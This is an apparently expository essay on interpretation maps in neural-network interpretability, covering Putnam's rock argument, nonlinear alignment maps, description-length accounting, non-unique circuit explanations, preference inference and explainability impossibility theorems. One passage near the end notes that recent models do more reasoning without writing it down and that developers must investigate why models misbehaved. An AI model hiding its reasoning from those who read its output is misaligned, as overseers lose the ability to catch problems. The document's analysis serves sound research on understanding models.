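An explanation of a network's internal steps needs an interpretation map, a rule that matches states of the network to states of the explanation. In ARC's explanation of its ten-parameter network, for example, activity in one of the two neurons means "the first number is smaller". That rule is short, but a map that can be as complicated as we like can match almost any system to almost any explanation. Philosophers ran into this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

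### Rocks and walls

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. This was an objection to the view that having a mind consists of running the right program, since a rock would then have a mind too. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

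The programs are finite-state automata, which have a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. An object runs an automaton if some mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states makes the physical changes follow the rule. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between A and B, and the object can be a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals, and call the rock's conditions during them s₁ to s₇. Outside influences such as light and gravity keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same condition twice.
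2. Define state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and state b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
3. Map a to A and b to B. The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA.

The same method works for any other automaton of this kind, by labeling the rock's condition each minute with the state the automaton would be in. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990, arguing that under the right interpretation the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

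Chalmers objects that the construction only describes what happened to the rock during those seven minutes. To run the program, the rock would have to move from a to b whenever it was in a, even if someone had kicked it at 12:03. The automaton may also have states that it didn't enter during the seven minutes, and the construction gives no physical counterpart for them. Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that a and b are unnatural states, put together only to get the desired result, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

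Both requirements are fairly easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and unused dial positions can stand for the states that didn't come up. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind.

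Automata with inputs are harder to match, but an object can still match one if it has a dial, keeps a complete record of its past inputs, and gives the right outputs. Each possible history of inputs then has its own physical state, which can be mapped to whatever state the automaton would have reached. For example, suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and records all its inputs, it counts as running the second machine's program, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

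Chalmers therefore proposes describing minds with automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and every combination of component states must lead to the right next state. One could still cheat by making every component record the states of all the others. But a three-component system would then triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude even these systems, but leaves finding one as an open problem.

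### Any network, any algorithm

A neural network has something close to a record of its inputs, because different inputs usually produce different activations. It also has separate parts, and researchers can intervene on them to test the kind of "what if" claim that Chalmers requires.

Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that it first computes whether the left pair matches. To test this, researchers run the network on one input, copy the part of the activations that supposedly encodes whether the left pair matches, and paste it into a run on another input. The test succeeds if the network then gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. The share of successful tests is called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

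Because the fact may be spread over many neurons, the researchers use an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

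- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The researchers prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
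- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two parts. For activations that occur without an intervention at that layer, the map makes each coordinate alone identify the whole set of activations. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any coordinate then determines the value of any variable in the algorithm.

Swapping coordinates between runs creates combinations that otherwise never occur. For each combination, the map's builder works out the algorithm's answer, finds activations that make the network give that answer, and has the map convert the combination into those activations. The network then passes every test because the map already contains the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Their proof doesn't show that training could find such a map.

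#### Maps for networks that can't do the task

Their experiments show that training can often find a map that works well, even when the network can't do the task. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the network kept the relevant facts in its earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

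The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all of them, and the IIA was 100% for models with random weights.

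These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the map can write new activations into the middle of a network. A network that can't find the right name may still output it when given suitable activations, so the map can find the name instead.

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but shared names with the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the researchers could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model. With the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model used something more general that the model had learned.

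Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction in the proof, but it also assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks don't always do this, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. Even the linear maps sometimes had an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. The researchers conclude that without an assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

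### Charging for the map

Description length offers a way to decide. If an explanation needs a map, the length of the map has to count too:

total = L(explanation) + L(map) + L(behaviour | explanation and map)

Gauderis and colleagues count the map's length as interpretation complexity. This complexity can rise when parts that need a nonlinear map replace parts that a linear map can interpret.

Suppose a layer of 16 neurons has 256 possible states, and the network answers yes or no depending on the state. Listing the answers takes 256 bits. The proposed explanation is that the layer contains two yes-or-no facts and the network answers yes when they agree. There are 16 possible rules for combining two such facts, so stating this one takes 4 bits. The map must then specify how to read the two facts from the neurons.

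| Map | Explanation | Map length | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only a list of answers | 0 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The signs of neurons 5 and 9 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| The signs of neurons 5 and 12, with 20 wrong answers | 4 | 10 | 106 | 120 |
| A lookup table for one fact, with the other always "yes" | 4 | 257 | 0 | 261 |
| A 90-bit program for one fact, with the other always "yes" | 4 | 91 | 0 | 95 |

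Naming a neuron takes 4 bits, and choosing which sign counts as yes takes 1 more. The lookup table makes one fact equal to the network's answer in every state. Because the other fact is always yes, the two facts agree exactly when the answer is yes. This works for any network with 256 distinct states, whatever the network does, but it takes more bits in total than a plain list of answers.

The problem with the program in the last row is harder to detect. The program works out the answer from the layer's state, and the total description is much shorter than the list. But the program gives the right answers on its own in 90 bits, so adding the explanation only makes the description longer. We therefore have to compare an explanation with its map alone as well as with a plain list.

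*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a similar point about a list of consecutive whole numbers. By Putnam's reasoning, the list runs any program if we map each number N to the program's Nth step. But the mapping just lists the steps of the computation. We can shorten it to "run the program for N steps", but the mapping then contains the program, and the list of numbers supplies only the step count.

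#### How long are real maps?

A linear map can take many bits to describe. A general rotation of 16 neurons has 120 free numbers, which take 960 bits at eight bits each. For 1,024 neurons, it has 523,776 free numbers and takes about 4.2 million bits. A map that only has to locate one yes-or-no fact may need far fewer bits, but someone has to find that shorter description before claiming the lower count.

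The online code can also measure a map's length, and it would give a long description for some of Sutter and colleagues' maps. With one random Pythia model, the map's loss dropped suddenly only after about 6,000 training steps, by which point training had gone through all of its million example interventions once. If the map was still no better than chance at choosing between two names throughout that first pass, an online code would have used about a million bits, while the algorithm itself can be stated in one sentence.

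The maps could also be simpler for better-trained networks. For the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, including on the initial random weights. Later in training, one or two layers were enough, and by the end a linear map was nearly perfect. This change would show up in the length of the shortest known map, but not in a report of only whether a map exists.

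#### Millhouse's criterion

Tyler Millhouse, in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), uses description length to judge claims that a physical system runs a program. For Millhouse, an interpretation consists of one function that maps the system's physical states to the program's states and another that maps the program's inputs to interventions on the system. The interpretation must preserve the program's counterfactuals, as Chalmers requires. Millhouse ranks the interpretations that meet this requirement by their length, measured as Kolmogorov complexity.

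By this standard, the machine that outputs zero and records its inputs is a poor prime tester. A map that interprets it as one has to work out which state a prime tester would be in after each input, so the map has to contain a prime tester. Interpreting the machine as one that always outputs zero takes only a few bits. Chalmers couldn't make the distinction between natural and unnatural states precise. Measuring the map's length replaces that distinction with a difference of degree. But a map, like any description, may be long only because nobody has found a shorter one.

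### When the language decides

By the invariance theorem, changing the description language changes description lengths by at most a constant. That is enough to rule out lookup tables in large systems, because a table's length grows with the number of states and eventually exceeds any constant. A table takes about a million bits for a million states and about a billion bits for a billion states, while a map based on the signs of two neurons takes 10 bits in both cases.

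The theorem is much less helpful for comparing two short maps. In the example above, the map that reads two signs totals 14 bits and the map with the 90-bit program totals 95. A language with a one-word command for that program could reverse the order, and a translator between two ordinary programming languages can easily take thousands of bits. More data wouldn't help, because neither map gets longer as the data grow.

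Fixing the language in advance prevents cheating, but it doesn't show that the language was the right choice. Surprise accounting has the same difficulty with its reference classes. A reasonable precaution is to repeat the comparison in several languages that people already use, and to treat the result as undecided if the ranking changes.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

Even with an agreed language, several explanations may be about equally short. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of very small networks. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or: it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every circuit.

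They first listed every circuit that still computes exclusive-or after the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then looked for every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then searching for neurons that pass the intervention tests for it. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings, including at least one for each.

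As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

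Choosing the shortest explanation would eliminate many of these. But Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than a completely different one. If all 45,543 interpretations were equally short, naming one would take 15.5 bits, and the tests would provide no reason to prefer it to the others.

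Some explanations that appear tied may not be equally good. A circuit counts as perfect if it works alone, even though the rest of the network may matter when everything is connected. A network with spare capacity may really contain several circuits that can each perform the task. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and include a justification for anything it leaves out. These criteria would rule out some candidates, but nobody has shown that only one would remain.

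Whether ties matter depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the tied explanations could be used to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But finding out which algorithm the network uses requires an experiment for which the tied explanations predict different results, and for some pairs there may be no such experiment.

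### Preferences and errors

Choosing between tied explanations matters most when they have different practical consequences. Someone who eats cake every day may want cake, or may want to be healthy and keep making bad decisions. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but an assistant trying to help this person needs to know which is true.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as a policy π, which gives the action an agent takes in each situation. It explains the policy with a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

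If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much value as the worst possible choice would.

One might hope that the true pair is simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, in four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a short routine. So apart from that routine, no pair can be shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
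2. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because one can build each of them from the policy with a few extra instructions. In one, the agent wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, it is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. In the third, it wants to do anything else and always chooses the worst option.
3. For any pair, one can reverse both the preferences and the planner. The agent now wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, so its behaviour is unchanged. The reversal takes only a few more bits.
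4. They expect the pair that people would consider reasonable to be longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify which actions are mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

Counting the bits needed to describe the map ruled out the lookup table in the earlier example, but it doesn't rule out the planner that acts by reflex. That planner is also a table of the agent's behaviour, but it takes few bits beyond what any other pair needs, because every pair that fits has to contain the policy in some form.

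These results also depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest possible description, so they state their main results only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

One reply to the fourth step is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself contain something like preferences and a planner, just as the shortest description of the planets' positions contains laws of motion and starting conditions. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones, and we could look for it inside the program. But this reply doesn't affect the third step, because the reversed pair would be nearly as short.

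A related reply is that the argument uses only behaviour, whereas researchers can also examine a network's activations to check whether it compares options before acting. Finding that it does could be evidence against the account that the agent acts by reflex. It wouldn't easily settle the sign of the agent's preferences, because the same internal number could represent how good an option is to an agent that picks the best one, or how bad it is to an agent that perversely picks the worst. Reading the activations would also require an interpretation map, with the problems that Sutter and colleagues describe.

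Another approach treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved, which would narrow the range of possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that people want roughly what evolution selects for.

Their own answer is to add "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about an agent's preferences or planner that can't be deduced from observation. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A code could include them by giving short codewords to preferences that people find plausible. The shortest explanation might then be the reasonable one, but only because of how the codewords were assigned, since the agent's behaviour fits other preferences equally well.

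## How short can a faithful explanation be?

If the description language is agreed and an explanation's length includes the interpretation map, how much of a network's behaviour can an explanation of a given length account for? Allowing more bits never makes the best explanation worse, but the improvement may come with the first few bits, or only when the explanation is as long as an exact copy of the network.

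### The curve of length against error

For each length k, let ε(k) be the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve. For the earlier list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, a 2-bit explanation left 816 bits unexplained and a 9-bit one left 88. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also uses κ(δ), the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most δ. This is useful when a safety requirement limits the error, whereas ε(k) is useful when the length is limited, for example because the reader has only ten minutes.

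Like Kolmogorov complexity, the exact curve can only be approached from above. Every explanation researchers find gives a point on or above it.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov proposed an idealised version of this curve, which Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, compare with several equivalent definitions. Let x be the complete list of a model's answers. An explanation is a set A of possible lists that includes x, such as "all lists that follow this rule with 100,000 exceptions". Its length is K(A), the length of the shortest program that prints the set. Picking x out of the set takes another log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of lists in A. The structure function is the smallest remainder for each length:

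h(k) = min { log₂|A| : x is in A and K(A) ≤ k }

The set A and x's position in it together describe x, so K(A) + log₂|A| is at least K(x), apart from small logarithmic terms. The curve therefore never falls below K(x) − k by more than those terms.

Suppose a model gives a million yes-or-no answers. They follow a 100-bit rule, except that a random tenth of them are wrong. Specifying the exceptions takes about 469,000 bits, so K(x) is about 469,000. Now compare this "noisy" list with a "deep" list that has the same length and the same Kolmogorov complexity, but whose curve falls as late as possible:

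| Length of explanation | Bits left, noisy list | Bits left, deep list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 469,000 | 999,900 |
| 200,000 | 269,000 | 800,000 |
| 400,000 | 69,000 | 600,000 |
| Just under 469,000 | almost 0 | 531,000 |
| 469,000 | 0 | 0 |

For the noisy list, the rule fits within 100 bits and captures all the structure. Each further bit of explanation removes only one bit of noise. For the deep list, a 400,000-bit explanation is no better than copying out the first 400,000 answers, but at about 469,000 bits the explanation can be a program that prints the entire list. Kolmogorov complexity is the same for both lists, so it doesn't determine how good a shorter explanation can be.

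Vereshchagin and Shen prove that nearly every shape between these extremes occurs for some list, as long as the shape is simple to describe. They know of no example of the deep kind that is more natural than the one their proof constructs. Deep lists have patterns that only an enormous computation can reveal. A short program for the deep list must run longer than any 400,000-bit program that eventually stops.

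An ordinary neural network can't produce an extreme case like this if its weights take much less space than its answers. Suppose the weights take 500,000 bits and the inputs are known. Networks of the same design can then produce at most 2^500,000 different lists of answers, and the set of all these lists has a short description. The curve therefore falls to 500,000 almost immediately. But the explanation behind that drop is only "it is some network of this design", which treats everything in the weights as noise. Kolmogorov's curve allows this because it assumes unlimited computation. Epiplexity avoids that assumption by measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn.

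### What an exact explanation requires

Rao's complexity gap theorem covers the end of the curve where the error reaches zero. An explanation shorter than the target's Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant must differ from the target on at least one input. If it matched the target on every input, its program would also be a program for the target, so the target's complexity couldn't be greater than the explanation's length.

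The complexity gap theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and it leaves open how often the explanation and the model differ. Suppose a model receives 64-bit inputs and follows a 100-bit rule, apart from a million randomly placed exceptions. An exact explanation must list the exceptions, which takes about 45 million bits. The rule alone is wrong on one input in 18 trillion. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion, since most people would call one error in 18 trillion negligible.

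A stronger result would give a minimum error for each length. Rao proves that, for a random yes-or-no function, an explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that broader claim is false. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the table has about 1,049,000 entries, and an explanation that lists 90% of them and guesses the rest is wrong on about 5% of the table. The proof adds up a small probability for every possible short explanation, and the total stays small only below the 18% limit. So a random function has no short explanation that is nearly right, but the minimum error falls gradually as the explanation grows.

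Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. We can explain such a function by dividing the input space into small cubes and listing one output for each. If L is 1, each input lies between 0 and 1, and we accept an error of 0.1, a function of two inputs needs 64 cubes and a function of ten needs 1.1 trillion. This is an upper bound for the worst case, and some functions of ten inputs need far less. The average of the ten inputs, for example, is just as smooth and can be explained in one line. Rao gives a lower bound for every smooth function, but the average is a counterexample to it.

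An explanation can be much shorter if it covers only a small region. Within a distance of 0.1 from any input, a single number predicts the smooth function's output to within 0.1. We need the 1.1 trillion entries only if we want the same accuracy everywhere and the function has no simpler pattern.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate all the model's output probabilities to any precision. If ℓ is the length of such an explanation in bits, then

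E[−log₂ M(y|x)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[K(y|x)] + c

Here x is a question, y is its right answer, and E[·] averages over pairs of questions and right answers. The term −log₂ M(y|x), which Suzuki and Wang call log-perplexity, is the surprisal of the right answer under the model, so it is small when the model performs well. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the right answer given the question. The constant c depends on the programming language and the program that reads explanations, but not on the model or the question.

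The proof turns the model and its explanation into a code for the answer. Someone who has the question x and the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and build a prefix code that matches them. The right answer y then has a codeword of about −log₂ M(y|x) bits. A fixed decoding routine, the explanation and the codeword form a program that prints y when given x. That program can't be shorter than K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does this. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

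Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold:

- The right answers are complex, even given the questions.
- The model predicts them well.
- The explanation is short enough for people to interpret.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability because people can't read or remember very long explanations. This is a sensible choice for an impossibility proof because it avoids defining what makes an explanation intelligible.

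### How much does the inequality force?

An answer's complexity can exceed its length by at most a constant, because a program can quote the answer. Suppose the right answer is 500 words long. At the 4.6 characters per word that Suzuki and Wang cite, plus spaces, it has 2,800 characters, or 22,400 bits. If the model gives it a surprisal of 2,000 bits, the inequality requires at most about 20,400 bits of explanation, apart from the constant. That is around 455 words, or about two minutes of reading at the 238 words per minute they also cite. English text is highly compressible, so the real requirement would be lower.

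Suzuki and Wang also point out that a model with seven billion parameters at 8 bits each is 56 billion bits long, and that reading it would take about 14 years without stopping. But this is the length of one explanation, the list of weights. The inequality doesn't show that every complete explanation has to be anywhere near as long.

The bound is weak because it averages over questions instead of adding them up. For the network that has memorised a hundred million unrelated telephone numbers, the inequality requires an explanation of only about 33 bits, the information in one ten-digit number. But an explanation that covers every name has to contain all the numbers, which takes 3.3 billion bits. We can repair the argument by treating all hundred million questions as one long question. The same proof then requires 3.3 billion bits for a model that answers them all correctly.

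Even this version requires a long explanation only when the answers contain a lot of information that is neither in the questions nor derivable from a short rule. Random variation in the answers doesn't make the required explanation longer, because it raises the model's surprisal as well as the answers' complexity. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if we replace the complexity of the answers with their entropy, the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length. They prove that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, using a task with one question and one incompressible answer, but this doesn't show that the gap is large in real tasks. They see little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment, and they hypothesize that no short program can match large models.

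That hypothesis is plausible for a general chatbot, which has to know many unrelated facts. But a list of those facts might then take up much of the required length, and people could look them up as needed. The network's methods of using the facts might still be short enough to explain.

The inequality also covers internal steps if we add the network's activations to its output. This could raise the requirement considerably, since GPT-2's twelve layers produce about 42 million bits of activations over 650 tokens, at the earlier figure of 5,376 bits per layer for each token. The true requirement may still be much lower, because the network calculates all its activations from the text and its weights.

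Suzuki and Wang recommend that AI governance assume explanations will always be incomplete. That is reasonable advice for current models, but their theorem provides little support for it. The theorem permits a complete explanation about as long as a typical answer, and it applies only to explanations that give every probability to any precision. A regulator could ask for an average error below 0.01 bits. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on approximate explanations to future work.

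Another of their results shows how much longer an exact explanation can be than an approximate one. They take a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability between two outcomes, at least one of whose shortest descriptions is extremely long. An exact account of the new distribution has to identify that outcome, so it can be arbitrarily long, yet the original distribution still predicts the new one with arbitrarily small KL divergence. On the curve of error against explanation length, nearly all the error disappears at the start, and a negligible remainder can last for millions of bits.

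### Partial explanations in practice

Leading interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations, though not because of these theorems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

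Much of Lindsey's argument is about urgency. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming less reliable for catching problems. Developers also need to find out why models misbehaved in particular incidents. Neither reason implies that a complete explanation would be too long.

Some failures to explain a network clearly have nothing to do with length. ARC's 432-parameter network remains mostly unexplained, although its weights take at most 13,824 bits, or about 300 words' worth. The weights describe the network completely and exactly, but researchers lack a description that shows why it works.

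*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) is more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, but after ordinary architecture improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

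Every part of a network might have a short explanation while the whole network still has a very long one. Describing a million neurons in 20 words each takes 20 million words, or about two months of non-stop reading, and those descriptions may still leave out how the neurons work together. An explanation of one answer can be much shorter if only a few neurons matter to it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire result on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9%.

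This gives a rough point on a curve of sparsity against error, but the number of neurons isn't a length in bits. If 800 of 10,000 neurons remain, identifying them takes about 4,000 bits per token, not counting a description of what they do. The flat end of the curve may also contain much of what makes a model strong, since the last small improvements in loss take the most training.

A partial explanation can avoid some of this length by answering a narrower question. "The network looks up each name in a stored list" takes a few hundred bits and leaves all 3.3 billion bits of the telephone numbers unexplained. But if someone only wants to know whether the network ever gives out numbers that their owners marked as private, the target is a single yes-or-no answer for each request, and a short rule might predict it perfectly. The explanation should specify which requests it covers, because a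 rule that holds for plain requests may fail for disguised ones.
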